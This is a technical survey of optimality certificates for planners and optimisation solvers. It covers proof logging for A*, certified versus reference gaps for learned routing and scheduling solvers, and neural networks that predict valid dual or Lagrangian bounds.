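Here u is the number of towns the truck has yet to visit, and m is 1 if the truck is away from A and 0 otherwise. The initial lemma holds because 0 + 2 × 2 + 0 = 4. The inductive lemma holds because no drive lowers the left side. Each drive adds 1 to c. A drive out of A also lowers 2u by at most 2 and raises m by 1, while a drive back to A lowers m by 1. At the goal, u and m are both 0, so the inequality becomes c ≥ 4, which proves the goal lemma.

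| Step of the plan | c | 2u | m | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at A | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Drive to B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Drive to A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Drive to C | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Drive to A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The sum stays at 4 because the plan has no unnecessary actions. If the truck went back to B before visiting C, the sum would rise to 6.

The expression 2u + m is an admissible heuristic because it is zero at every goal state and no action lowers it by more than the action's cost. Any heuristic h with these two properties gives a certificate of the same form, c + h(s) ≥ h(initial state).

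Dold and colleagues write φ and the proofs as pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are linear inequalities with whole-number coefficients over variables that are 0 or 1. One set of variables describes the state before an action, and another describes the state after it. The cost is written in binary, so a cost of up to a million takes only about 20 variables. Like other cutting-plane proofs, these proofs combine and round inequalities, but they can also introduce a variable that represents whether a whole constraint is true, which makes it possible to build a complicated φ from simpler parts.

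An existing program, VeriPB, checks the proofs in time polynomial in their size. Helmert and Schindler point out that the check is fast because the certificate includes proofs of the three lemmas. Deciding whether the lemmas hold given only φ is coNP-complete. A certificate exists for every true lower bound, but it is not guaranteed to be short.

### Recording the proof during the search

A* can write this certificate as it runs. When it expands a state s reached at cost g, it records the condition "the state is s and the cost is at least g". For each state still waiting to be expanded when the search ends, the heuristic supplies a condition and a proof that no plan through that state can cost less than B. φ holds when at least one of these conditions holds.

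The inductive lemma then follows from how A* works. Any action from an expanded state leads to another expanded state, which A* reached at no greater cost, or to a waiting state, which the heuristic's proof covers. B is unknown until the search finds a plan, so A* writes placeholders and fills them in at the end.

Recording a state takes time proportional to the number of facts, as does generating it. The proof for each action adds a fixed amount of work to a step that A* performs anyway. Dold and colleagues conclude that logging slows the search by at most a constant factor, provided that logging the heuristic's reasoning also slows the heuristic by at most a constant factor. They show that pattern databases and h<sup>max</sup> meet this requirement. A pattern database needs one condition for the whole search, that the cost so far plus the stored distance is at least B, and one proof that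 every action preserves it. For h<sup>max</sup>, the planner has to write a new proof for each state it evaluates.

A constant factor can still be large, and it multiplies the running time of the search, which may already be exponential. Dold and colleagues derived the factor theoretically but did not measure it.

To check the result, VAL first confirms that the plan works and computes its cost. The optimality verifier then takes that cost, the original task and the certificate, confirms that the constraints describe the task correctly, and passes the three proofs to VeriPB. A mistake in A* or the heuristic can make the certificate fail, but it can't make a false bound pass.

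### Five requirements and one set of measurements

Dold and colleagues built on the work of Mugdan and colleagues, who had set out five requirements for such certificates:

- Soundness: if the verifier accepts a certificate, the bound is true.
- Completeness: every true bound has a certificate.
- Efficient generation: writing the certificate adds at most polynomial overhead to planning.
- Efficient verification: checking takes polynomial time.
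- Generality: many kinds of planner can produce certificates.

One of the two methods Mugdan and colleagues tested, compilation, adds a cost counter to the task and allows only plans cheaper than the one in question. A second planner then has to prove that the new task has no solution, and certificates for that kind of proof already existed. The method works for a plan from any source, but it can be exponentially slower than finding the plan.

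One example is a task with n lights and a switch for each. With a good heuristic, A* needs n expansions to find a plan that turns on all the lights. In a modified version of the task, only n − 1 switches can be used, but the heuristic does not detect that this is too few until n − 1 lights are on. For 20 lights, the search expands 1,048,555 states instead of 20.

The other method is a proof system that records the planner's reasoning about costs. Suppose a state has two possible actions. One costs 6 and leads to a state with a lower bound of 2, and the other costs 4 and leads to a state with a lower bound of 5. The first state's bound is then the smaller of 6 + 2 and 4 + 5, which is 8. Repeating this step carries bounds back from the goal to the initial state. The system is sound and complete, but Dold and colleagues argue that it suits heuristics that search forwards, such as h<sup>max</sup>,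 better than pattern databases. They conjecture that their own certificates are more general.

Mugdan and colleagues also ran experiments on standard competition tasks. Planning had a limit of 30 minutes and 3.5 GiB of memory, and verification had another four hours. These are the results for the 1,190 tasks in which every action costs 1:

| Method | Solved without a certificate | Certificate written | Certificate verified |
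|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation, h<sup>max</sup> | 549 | 292 | 278 |
| Compilation, merge-and-shrink heuristic | 549 | 339 | 316 |
| Proof system, no heuristic | 413 | 372 | 364 |
| Proof system, h<sup>max</sup> | 448 | 380 | 324 |

The search without a heuristic solved the fewest tasks but had the most verified certificates. With h<sup>max</sup>, the certificate needs a separate proof for every state that the heuristic ruled out, so the files were larger and more of them exceeded the limits. Including another 637 tasks with varying action costs, the h<sup>max</sup> planner solved 793 tasks and had verified certificates for 558 of them (70%). Writing certificates in the proof system made planning about ten times slower on average. Every certificate that the verifier finished checking was valid.

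### New work in 2026

No comparable table exists yet for the pseudo-Boolean certificates. As of June 2026, Dold's *Publications* page listed no experimental follow-up for planning, and none of the papers accepted for 2026 by ICAPS, the main planning conference, mentions optimality certificates or proof logging in its title.

The theory is better verified. In June 2026, Dmitriy Traytel published *Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning*, a computer-checked version of the 2025 paper's proofs, including those for A* and both heuristics. Traytel guided Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash through the part that ends with the soundness theorem, and Claude Fable 5 did the rest with little help.

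Helmert and Schindler compared planning certificates with those for hardware circuits, where the question is whether a circuit can ever reach a forbidden state. They showed how to convert any planning certificate into a hardware certificate. In 2024, the hardware field's competition began requiring certificates, and 21 of those submitted were invalid. Checking usually took a fraction of the solving time. These results are encouraging for planning, although some planning techniques, such as skipping different orderings of the same actions, cannot yet be certified efficiently.

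*LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) proves a heuristic correct once for a whole domain, meaning a family of tasks with the same kinds of action. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, writes the heuristic as a program in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. It also writes a proof that the heuristic is zero at goal states and that no action lowers it by more than that action's cost. Lean's small proof checker determines whether the proof is valid, so nobody has to trust the language model.

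One of the domains, Miconic, has a lift that carries passengers between floors. The heuristic there is

2 × (passengers waiting) + (passengers aboard) + (other floors the lift must visit)

where the passenger counts include only those who have yet to reach their destinations. Each waiting passenger must board and leave, each passenger aboard must leave, and one move reaches at most one of the required floors. No action lowers the total by more than 1, just as no drive lowers 2u + m by more than 1 in the truck task.

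GPT-5.6 Sol produced proved heuristics for all 13 domains, averaging $17.30 and 70 minutes per domain. With five minutes per task, LeanPlan solved 348 of 1,170 test tasks optimally, while Scorpion, a leading optimal planner without machine-checked guarantees, solved 272. Much of the advantage came from one domain, Spanner, where LeanPlan solved 72 tasks and Scorpion solved 30. LeanPlan still led 276 to 242 in the other domains.

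LeanPlan doesn't write a certificate for each task, so a user who wants to confirm a result has to trust the running program, including Lean's compiler and the code that reads the task description. The proofs also rely on assumptions about the domain, which LeanPlan checks before each search. It rejected three test tasks that did not meet them. It currently supports only tasks in which every action costs 1.

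### Certifying a plan from a language model

When a language model writes out a plan directly, there is no search from which to extract a proof that the plan is optimal. A user can still certify the plan, but needs a formal description of the task and a separate search for the lower bound.

If the request was in English, someone has to translate it into facts and actions, and a mistake can make the proof irrelevant. *RPX* (2026), a certificate system for rewritten mixed-integer programs, leaves this translation outside its guarantee, and so do the planning certificates. Even expert descriptions contain errors. In a task from a 2023 planning competition, LeanPlan's checks found a tile listed as clear although a robot was standing on it, which allowed a second robot to move there. A planner could have proved a plan optimal for that task even if real robots following it would have collided.

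Once VAL has confirmed that the plan works and has cost U, the user needs a lower bound of U to prove it optimal. Sometimes the heuristic's value at the initial state is already U, as in the truck task, and no search is necessary. Otherwise A* has to keep going until no waiting state has g + h below U. If the plan is optimal, A* expands essentially the same states as an optimal planner would without the plan. Knowing U lets the search discard every state with g + h ≥ U, which saves memory, but most of the work remains. If the plan is not optimal, a completed search finds a lower-cost one. Either way, the user has solved the task optimally and no longer needs the language model's plan.

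For large tasks, that search often takes too long. LeanPlan's competition tests included 595 tasks with more objects than any training task in their domain. LeanPlan solved 53 of them within the five-minute time limit, and Scorpion solved 13. A language model might write a valid plan for a task that neither planner solved, but neither could have shown within that limit that the plan was optimal.

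An unfinished search still provides a bound, because no plan can cost less than the smallest g + h among the waiting states. If the language model's plan costs 60 and the search stops when that value is 50, the certified gap is 20%. The three lemmas can also prove this bound, with B = 50. A firm that plans similar deliveries every day could also prove a heuristic valid once and reuse it to bound each new plan.

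## Learned planners measured against proven optima

### Two meanings of "gap"

Machine-learning papers usually report a plan's quality as a "gap", but many measure it from the best solution known instead of from a lower bound. In their survey of neural routing solvers, Ba and colleagues define a tour's optimality gap as its excess over the best-known tour, which they take from the heuristic LKH-3, and describe this as common practice.

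Suppose a plan costs C, the best-known plan costs R, and L is a lower bound. The optimum lies between L and R, so

(C − R)/R ≤ true excess ≤ (C − L)/L.

The left side is the reference gap and the right side is the certified gap. If C is 105, R is 103 and L is 100, the reference gap is 1.9%, the certified gap is 5%, and the true excess is between them. The reference gap never overstates the true excess but can understate it. For example, a planner that finds the same suboptimal plan as the reference has a reference gap of 0%.

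Best-known values can also change quickly. In January 2026, Queiroga, Martinelli and colleagues invited teams to improve the best routes that leading heuristics had found for 100 delivery problems with 1,000 to 10,000 customers (*The XL Instances and the CVRPLib Best Known Solution Challenge*, 2026). Within 30 days, the teams had found better routes for 99 of the problems. The largest change was on a problem with 9,570 customers, where the cost fell from 106,791 to 106,344. A learned solver that matched the first figure would have had a reference gap of zero before the challenge and 0.42% after it. The teams competed to find better routes, not lower bounds, so the results don't show how much further the costs could fall.

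CVRPLib, which hosts these problems, accepts a better solution once it passes a check, but accepts a claim of optimality only with a citable reference for the method. Its older X set has 100 delivery problems with 100 to 1,000 customers each, and 61 of them have proven optima. According to Queiroga and colleagues, researchers widely believe that most of the other best-known solutions are also optimal and that the rest are within 0.01% of optimal. A reference gap of several percent on this set is therefore almost entirely excess over the true optimum.

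### Certified optima for a published heuristic

A heuristic can look good for years if researchers compare it only with other heuristics. *Exact Anchoring and a Dualization-Based Matheuristic for Bi-Level Dual-Defense Network Interdiction* (Yeh, 2026) tests one of Yeh's own methods against proven optima. In network interdiction, a defender changes a network to make an attacker's shortest route as long as possible. Because the defender is maximising this length, an optimality certificate needs an upper bound on it.

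Yeh obtained one from the dual of the shortest-path problem. The dual assigns each junction a number, with 0 at the attacker's origin, and the numbers at the two ends of a link may not differ by more than the link's length. The largest number the destination can have is the length of the shortest route. The defender's choices and these numbers then fit into a single mixed-integer program.

A free solver proved optimality for all 18 of the smaller problems, 17 of them in under ten seconds. The heuristic's published averages were on average 3.55% below the proven values (1.40% on three-row grids and 5.70% on five-row grids). The bound is slightly loose because the program leaves out a small supply cost that the full objective subtracts. But Yeh built complete plans from the certified solutions, and these were 3.35% better than the published averages even after subtracting the supply cost, so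 most of the gap came from the published plans rather than the loose bound.

None of the 18 larger problems was solved to proven optimality within 15 minutes. The best solutions and their bounds were 0.95% to 5.88% apart, and a second run on one problem returned a solution 3.7% worse than the first. On a problem with a proven optimum, three runs took different times but gave the same value. The heuristic was designed by hand, but researchers could miss the same kind of shortfall in a learned planner if they compared it only with other planners.

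### Tours and delivery routes

Neural routing solvers do well on problems like those in their training data. Ba and colleagues first ran them on cities scattered uniformly at random, as most papers do, and then on 228 benchmark tours that include national road-trip problems and chip designs. All the solvers had trained on uniformly scattered cities. These are some of their average reference gaps:

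| Method | 1,000 uniform cities | Benchmarks, under 1,000 cities | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | Benchmarks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LKH-3 (conventional) | 0% | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.08% | 228 |
| Random insertion | 13.1% | 10.6% | 15.3% | 16.4% | 228 |
| Nearest neighbour | 25.0% | 25.3% | 26.7% | 25.0% | 228 |
| BQ (learned) | 2.3% | 5.0% | 19.0% | 52.0% | 164 |
| LEHD (learned, one pass) | 3.1% | 4.9% | 20.1% | 49.4% | 186 |
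| L2R (learned) | 4.5% | 5.9% | 9.2% | 8.5% | 228 |
| DRHG (learned, 1,000 rounds) | 0.4% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 4.5% | 228 |

A solver failed on a benchmark if it ran out of memory or time, or its tour was more than twice as long as the best known. The averages exclude failures, so LEHD's 49.4% covers only the 11 tours it solved out of the 50 largest. DRHG, which repeatedly rebuilds parts of a tour, came closest to LKH-3. In the middle size group, it took about 48 minutes per tour, while LKH-3 took less than 11 minutes and found much shorter tours.

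Larger networks can help with larger problems. *Efficient Decoder Scaling Strategy for Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) trained solvers only on 100-city tours and tested them on 1,000 uniformly scattered cities. The gap fell from 2.17% for the smallest network to 0.58% for the largest, though clustered cities remained harder. Clustered customers are also harder in delivery problems. In *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026), LEHD's gap was 3.3% for uniformly scattered customers and 6.7% for clustered ones. For an older solver, AM, the gap rose from 22% to 75%.

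Gaps can grow even more when the problem's rules change. *SPACE* (2026) compares three solvers that came within about 2% of the reference on a familiar delivery problem. On problems with several depots, which were absent from their training, their gaps ranged from 15% to 67%. In *LaT* (2026), a solver called MVMoE had an average gap of 10.3% on a standard set of deliveries with time windows, and a new training method reduced this only to 9.9%.

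Queiroga and colleagues describe XML, a set of 10,000 varied delivery problems with 100 customers each and a proven optimal cost for every problem. The solver in *Constraints Matrix Diffusion based Generative Neural Solver for Vehicle Routing Problems* (2026) averaged about 5.8% above the optimum on XML problems that were the same size as its training problems but had different features.

For tours, the subtour bound is usually tight enough to reveal most of these excesses. If the bound is 1% below the optimum, a tour 20% too long has a certified gap of 21%. A tour only 0.1% too long still has a certified gap of 1.1%, nearly all of it due to the bound, so certifying DRHG's best tours would require comb inequalities and branching. For deliveries, the 61 proofs on the X set came from specialised exact algorithms that many researchers developed over decades.

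A benchmark average describes only the problems tested and puts no limit on the excess for a new one. SIL, another learned solver in the survey, had an average excess of 8.6% on the smaller benchmark tours when it built each tour in one pass. Used the same way on 99 delivery problems from the X set, it failed on 34 and averaged 40% on the others.

### Job-shop schedules

In a job shop, each job is a series of operations that must run in a fixed order, each on a particular machine. A machine can run only one operation at a time. The aim is usually to finish the last job as early as possible. A dispatching rule builds the schedule by choosing which waiting job to run next, and a learned dispatcher makes the same choice with a trained network.

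A common test set, by Éric Taillard, has 80 instances, from 15 jobs on 15 machines to 100 jobs on 20. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) and *Policy-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Hyperheuristics for Job-Shop Scheduling Problems* (2026) both use it to test reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trial and error. *Solving the Job Shop Scheduling Problem with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) gives average gaps for the three smallest sizes:

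| Jobs × machines | Learned dispatcher (RGATv2) | Most work remaining first | Shortest operation first | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 18.5% | 19.2% | 25.9% | 31.4% |
| 20 × 15 | 17.0% | 23.4% | 32.8% | 34.0% |
| 20 × 20 | 18.8% | 21.8% | 27.8% | 33.1% |

The network beat every simple rule but was still far from the best-known schedules. Only some of those schedules are proven optimal. For the rest, the network's true excess over the optimum could be larger than the reference gap. For example, if an instance's lower bound were 2% below its best-known schedule, a reference gap of 18% would mean a true excess of between 18% and 20.4%.

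A job-shop lower bound tends to be looser when it ignores more of the problem. Two simple bounds are the total work on the busiest machine and the total length of the longest job. Suppose two jobs each need 4 hours on machine 1 and then 4 hours on machine 2. Both bounds are 8 hours, but the best schedule takes 12, so even an optimal schedule would have a certified gap of 50%. Machine 2 must wait 4 hours for its first job, and adding this wait to its 8 hours of work gives a bound of 12, which closes the gap. With 100 such jobs, the simple machine bound would be 400 hours and the optimum 404, a difference of 1%. Simple bounds therefore tend to be tighter when there are many more jobs than machines.

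Modern solvers can produce much tighter bounds than these simple ones. *Minimizing the makespan in job shop scheduling under conflict graph constraints* (2026) studies a variant that further restricts which jobs can run at the same time, using randomly generated instances and others adapted from Taillard's set and an older one. The best of its four formulations proved optimality on 49 of 90 instances, with an average gap of 0.276% between the best schedule and the bound. The average gap on the 41 open instances is therefore at most about 0.6%. On such instances, an 18% certified gap would come almost entirely from a poor schedule, not a loose bound. But the extra restrictions change the problem, so these figures don't show how tight the bounds are on Taillard's original instances.

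In a flexible job shop, an operation can run on any of several machines. *High-Multiplicity Flexible Job Shops* (2026) evaluates a hand-designed scheduling method on problems derived from 169 public instances. It compares the schedules with a fluid lower bound, which treats jobs as divisible work that can flow between machines. Averaging the load in the three-job example is the same kind of relaxation, so the measured gap may exist mostly because the bound is below the optimum.

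Çetinkaya and colleagues had a language model write rules for single-machine scheduling. There are no exact results to compare these rules against above 100 jobs, where a good rule would be most useful.

### Plans from language models

A language model's plan can contain an impossible step, or it can work but be longer than necessary. Corrêa and colleagues measured only the first problem in their tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro. In Blocksworld, where a robot hand rearranges towers of blocks, they noticed that the model often put every block on the table and then built the goal towers from scratch. This always works, but it wastes steps if part of a tower is already correct. They write that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be the shortest possible.

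Earlier models failed mainly in the first way. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) tested models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Depending on the prompting method, 46% to 64% of the plans for solvable tasks contained an action that could not run at that point. Of the plans that succeeded, 83% had the optimal length.

Bohnet and colleagues separated the two failures for Gemini 3 Pro by designing Blocksworld tasks whose optimal cost follows from a formula. In one task, the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks are stacked on block 3 and three on block 16. The hand must pick up and put down each of these ten blocks, which takes 20 actions, and then do the same with block 3, which takes 2 more. Every plan therefore needs at least 22 actions. Gemini's plan is optimal because it has exactly 22.

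| Kind of task | Tasks | Valid plans | Optimal plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal block in increasingly tall towers | 48 | 13 | 13 |
| Height, towers and goals all increasing | 33 | 16 | 16 |
| One goal block in every tower | 43 | 14 | 9 |
| Two goal blocks in every tower | 50 | 18 | 5 |

In the first two groups, every valid plan was optimal. With two goal blocks per tower, the best order alternates between towers, and the 13 valid but suboptimal plans had 20% to 46% more actions than necessary. The excess did not grow steadily with difficulty. In the group with one goal block in every tower, Gemini's plan for 34 towers had 456 actions when 268 were enough, but its plan for 49 towers was optimal.

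The formula works only because the tasks have a special structure. Bohnet and colleagues also ran A* with LM-cut, a general-purpose admissible heuristic based on landmarks. It timed out after 60 seconds on nearly every task, including the one with the 22-action plan, so it did not prove that plan optimal.

The tests by Pereira and colleagues indicate how often general methods can finish such a proof. On 900 competition tasks with a five-minute limit, A* with LM-cut found and proved a cheapest plan for 198, Scorpion for 221 and LeanPlan for 281. Eight of the ten domains also appear in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, who generated new tasks with the same range of sizes:

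| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro: valid plan | Scorpion: proven cheapest plan | LeanPlan: proven cheapest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 76% | 12% | 22% |
| Childsnack | 98% | 10% | 18% |
| Floortile | 56% | 22% | 22% |
| Miconic | 80% | 44% | 41% |
| Rovers | 36% | 19% | 20% |
| Sokoban | 33% | 34% | 33% |
| Spanner | 100% | 33% | 80% |
| Transport | 67% | 19% | 16% |
| All eight | 68% | 24% | 32% |

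The tasks were not identical, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, proofs of optimality were about as common as Gemini's valid plans. In Childsnack, which involves making and serving sandwiches, Gemini solved nearly every task, but neither planner could prove a plan optimal for even a fifth of them. For most of Gemini's plans there, a five-minute search would have left only a partial bound, and a large certified gap could have come from either a poor plan or the unfinished search.

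## Learned systems that supply their own bound

Conventional solvers often take much longer to prove a bound than a learned planner takes to produce a plan. A neural network can produce a bound in milliseconds. It is safer for the network to predict the multipliers of a dual solution than to predict the bound itself as a single number. Any multipliers that meet the conditions for weak duality give a true bound, so a poor prediction only makes the bound looser. A directly predicted bound could be too high, which would make bad plans look good.

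### Completing a guess into a valid bound

Suppose a grid must supply 100 megawatts (MW) for one hour. One generator costs $20 per megawatt-hour and can supply up to 60 MW. Another costs $50 and can supply up to 80 MW. The cheapest dispatch takes 60 MW from the first and 40 MW from the second, for $3,200.

To find a lower bound, choose any price λ for a megawatt-hour. The outputs p₁ and p₂ add up to 100, so

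20p₁ + 50p₂ = 100λ + (20 − λ)p₁ + (50 − λ)p₂.

If λ is above a generator's cost, that generator's term is negative, and it is lowest when the generator runs at full capacity. Every dispatch therefore costs at least

100λ − 60 × max(0, λ − 20) − 80 × max(0, λ − 50).

| Guessed price λ | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| $0 | $0 |
| $20 | $2,000 |
| $45 | $3,000 |
| $50 | $3,200 |
| $60 | $2,800 |
| $200 | −$2,800 |

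A price of $50 proves that the $3,200 dispatch is optimal. The other prices give weaker bounds, and $200 gives a useless one, but all the bounds are valid.

In *Dual Lagrangian Learning for Conic Optimization*, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2024) built a network that predicts the multipliers y on the main constraints. Its last layer makes them non-negative where necessary. A formula then computes the multipliers on the variables' own limits from r = c − Aᵀy, the same subtraction that repairs a solver's rounded multipliers. For each variable, the multiplier on the lower limit is max(r, 0) and the multiplier on the upper limit is max(−r, 0). They proved that the completed solution always meets the conditions for weak duality and gives the best bound possible for the predicted y.

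The network can be trained without solved examples. Every bound is valid, so a higher one is always better, and training adjusts the network to raise the average bound.

The method also works for nonlinear convex problems. In a convex problem, any weighted average of two feasible solutions is feasible and costs no more than the same average of their costs. Tanneau and Van Hentenryck tested the method on linear relaxations of knapsack problems, where the goal is to choose the most valuable items that fit within several limits, and on a nonlinear production-planning problem. The knapsack bounds were on average 0.07% to 1.93% from the optimum, depending on the problem's size, and never more than 3.31% away. The production-planning bounds were on average 0.23% to 1.03% from the optimum, but the worst was 21.7% below it, which would give even an optimal plan a certified gap of 28%.

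The networks were about 1,000 times faster than commercial solvers, though the networks ran on a GPU and the solvers on CPUs. Tanneau and Van Hentenryck also tried DC3, a general method that corrects a network's output in steps. On production planning, the corrected multipliers often still violated the conditions, and in those cases they gave no valid bound.

The simple formula requires every variable to have finite limits. Without them, the completion may involve solving another optimisation problem. A user can add large artificial limits instead, but these can make the bound very loose.

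### A dispatch and its bound from two networks

Klamkin and colleagues combined a network that predicts a dispatch with another that predicts its bound. The system returns the predicted dispatch if the certified gap is within a tolerance the user chooses, such as 1%. Otherwise a conventional solver computes an optimal dispatch. Every answer is therefore within the tolerance, however badly the networks perform.

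The dispatch network proposes an output for each generator within that generator's limits. These outputs may not add up to the demand, so a repair layer adjusts them. In the two-generator example, suppose the network proposes 40 MW from each. The total is 20 MW short and the generators have 60 MW of spare capacity between them, so the layer raises each generator by a third of its own spare capacity, to 46.7 and 53.3 MW. This dispatch costs $3,600. If the other network predicts a price of $45, the bound is $3,000 and the certified gap is 20%. The dispatch actually costs 12.5% more than the optimum, but the system has only the bound to compare it with, so with a 1% tolerance it would call the solver.

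Power lines on a real grid also have limits. The model allows overloads but adds a large penalty to the cost, so every balanced dispatch within the generators' limits counts as feasible. A large avoidable overload would make the certified gap too big to pass. The bound network predicts one price for the overall balance and one multiplier for each line, and the formula computes the rest.

Klamkin and colleagues tested the system on three grids modelled on the European transmission system. Each test had 240,000 queries with different demands, equivalent to simulating 24 hours under 10,000 scenarios.

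| Grid | Loads | Generators | Lines | Solver, all queries | Networks, all queries | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1354_pegase | 673 | 260 | 1,991 | 90.8 s | 0.03 s | 28 min |
| 2869_pegase | 1,491 | 510 | 4,582 | 199.7 s | 0.09 s | 32 min |
| 9241_pegase | 4,895 | 1,445 | 16,049 | 711.2 s | 0.64 s | 70 min |

The solver was a strong baseline. It used the open-source program HiGHS and added a line's limit only when a solution violated it, much as Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson added loop conditions. On the largest grid, this was about 250 times faster than a standard formulation. The timing also favours the solver, because it assumes that 24 processors share the work perfectly and excludes each problem's setup time. However, the networks ran on an Nvidia H200 GPU, so the two methods were compared on different kinds of hardware.

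Klamkin and colleagues trained the networks in two ways. Standard training reduces the average gap. Targeted training counts only the part of each gap above 1%, because smaller gaps would pass a 1% test anyway. These are the average speedups of the whole system, including the queries that went to the solver:

| Grid | Training | 0.5% tolerance | 1% tolerance | 2% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
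| 1354_pegase | Standard | 168× | 589× | 1,646× |
| 1354_pegase | Targeted at 1% | 1.9× | 1,783× | 2,164× |
| 2869_pegase | Standard | 109× | 333× | 1,673× |
| 2869_pegase | Targeted at 1% | 50× | 388× | 1,799× |
| 9241_pegase | Standard | 82× | 707× | 959× |
| 9241_pegase | Targeted at 1% | 64× | 925× | 1,113× |

A speedup of 925 on the largest grid means that all 240,000 queries took about 0.77 seconds. The networks took 0.64 seconds of this, leaving the solver time for only about 40 queries of average difficulty. At a 2% tolerance, the system took hardly longer than the networks alone, so almost every dispatch passed.

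Stricter tolerances can remove most of the benefit. At 0.5%, the targeted networks on the smallest grid were only 1.9 times faster than the solver, so the solver still did about half its original work. Their training had not rewarded reducing a gap of 0.9% to 0.4%. The 0.5% guarantee still held for every answer but took far longer to provide. A user therefore needs to choose the tolerance before training the networks.

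The speedups also exclude training time. On the largest grid, training took about as long as solving six batches of 240,000 queries each with the conventional solver, and on the smallest it took as long as 18 or 19 batches. The system is worthwhile for an operator who runs such simulations every day, but not for one who runs a single study.

The test demands came from the same sampling method as the training demands. On unfamiliar demands, more dispatches might fail the check, which would slow the system down, but the guarantee would still hold. A strict proof would have to allow for rounding in the final sums, as the certificate for the 85,900-city tour does.

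### Why discrete problems are harder

Economic dispatch has no yes-or-no decisions, and strong duality means that better networks can bring the certified gap as close to zero as the user likes. In a discrete problem, the gap may stay large even if the plan and the multipliers are optimal. In the three-job example, the best multipliers give a lower bound of 6 hours, but the optimal schedule takes 8. A system with a 1% tolerance would therefore send this problem to the solver every time.

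Lagrangian relaxation can give a better bound than a linear program because it keeps some of the discrete rules. It removes only the constraints that make the problem difficult and charges for violating them. Suppose the difficult constraints are Ax ≥ b. For any multipliers π ≥ 0, find the x that minimises

c·x + π·(b − Ax)

subject to all the other rules, including the rule that certain variables are whole numbers. For a feasible plan, b − Ax is never positive, so the extra term cannot raise the plan's cost. The minimum is therefore a lower bound on the cost of every feasible plan.

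This bound is valid for any π ≥ 0, so a network can predict π. A conventional program must still solve the remaining problem exactly, so the user has to trust that program or check its answer. The best Lagrangian bound is at least as high as the linear relaxation's bound, but it can still be below the optimum. In the three-job example, keeping the jobs whole and replacing the two finishing-time constraints with penalties gives a bound of at most 6 hours.

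### Learned multipliers for tours

In 1970, Michael Held and Richard Karp devised a Lagrangian relaxation for tours that uses 1-trees. A 1-tree connects all the cities but one without forming a loop, then links the remaining city to two of the others. Every tour is a 1-tree, so the shortest 1-tree is never longer than the shortest tour. A computer can find the shortest 1-tree quickly.

In a 1-tree, some cities may have more than two links and others only one. Held and Karp give each city a weight, which may be negative, and add it to the length of every link at that city. A tour uses two links at every city, so the weights change the length of every tour by the same amount, twice their sum. Subtracting this amount from the length of the shortest 1-tree under the new lengths gives a lower bound on the original length of the shortest tour, whatever the weights.

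*Learning Lagrangian Multipliers for the Travelling Salesman Problem* (Parjadis, Cappart and colleagues, 2023) uses a five-city example to show how tolls on cities can raise a lower bound. The shortest tour has length 62, and the shortest 1-tree gives a lower bound of 50. In that 1-tree, one city has four links and two cities have only one. A toll of 4 at the city with four links and −2 at each city with one link raises the bound to 59.

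Solvers usually improve the tolls over many rounds. Parjadis and colleagues trained a network to predict good starting tolls, again by training it to raise the bound. They used the predictions in a branch-and-bound solver with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. The solver started with an upper bound 2% above the optimal tour length.

| Test problems | Solved without network | Solved with network | Average gap without | Average gap with |
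|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random cities | 41 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 0.88% | 0.48% |
| 200 random cities | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 1.82% | 0.59% |
| 100 clustered cities | 38 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 0.19% | 0.08% |
| 200 clustered cities | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0.68% | 0.38% |
| Large integrality gap | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0.32% | 0.31% |

The gaps are for problems the solver did not finish. In another test, Parjadis and colleagues gave the solver the optimal tour's length at the start. This setup is closer to certifying a good plan from a learned planner. The network again reduced the remaining gap on random problems with 200 cities, from 1.16% to 0.43%. But it barely changed the number of completed proofs for problems with 100 cities, because the solver without it already finished 48 of 50 in both the random and clustered sets.

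The best tolls give exactly the subtour bound, so for the 42-city problem of 1954, even a perfect network could prove a lower bound of only 697, two units below the length of the shortest tour. This limit may help explain why the network made so little difference on the problems built to have a large integrality gap. All of these problems are far smaller than those that Concorde solves routinely, so while the experiment shows that predicted tolls improve one solver, it does not show that they make new proofs possible.

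### Multipliers for other discrete problems

Constraint programming solves scheduling problems with complicated rules, such as which shifts may follow one another, but its solvers lack a general way to compute bounds. In *Learning Valid Dual Bounds in Constraint Programming*, Bessa, Dabert and colleagues (2024) give each rule its own copy of the decisions, penalise disagreements between the copies, and solve each rule's problem separately. A neural network predicts the penalties. Their problems maximise profit, and they prove that whatever penalties the network predicts, the result is a valid upper bound on the maximum profit.

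On knapsack problems with 50 items, using only the network's predictions cut the average solving time from 158 seconds to 36. The search examined about six times as many cases because the bounds were weaker, but it skipped the slow process of improving the multipliers. With 100 items, the weaker bounds mattered more, and the predictions alone solved 25 of 50 problems within two hours. The usual process solved 41, and starting that process from a prediction solved 49.

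For shift scheduling, the predictions alone solved 20 of 50 problems in the hardest group, against 13 for the usual process, but the usual process solved more in the other two groups. On unfamiliar knapsack problems, the network did worse than the usual process until it had two more hours of training on similar examples. It was then fastest on 25 of 30 problems but timed out on four others. Every bound remained valid, but an unlucky prediction could make the search much longer.

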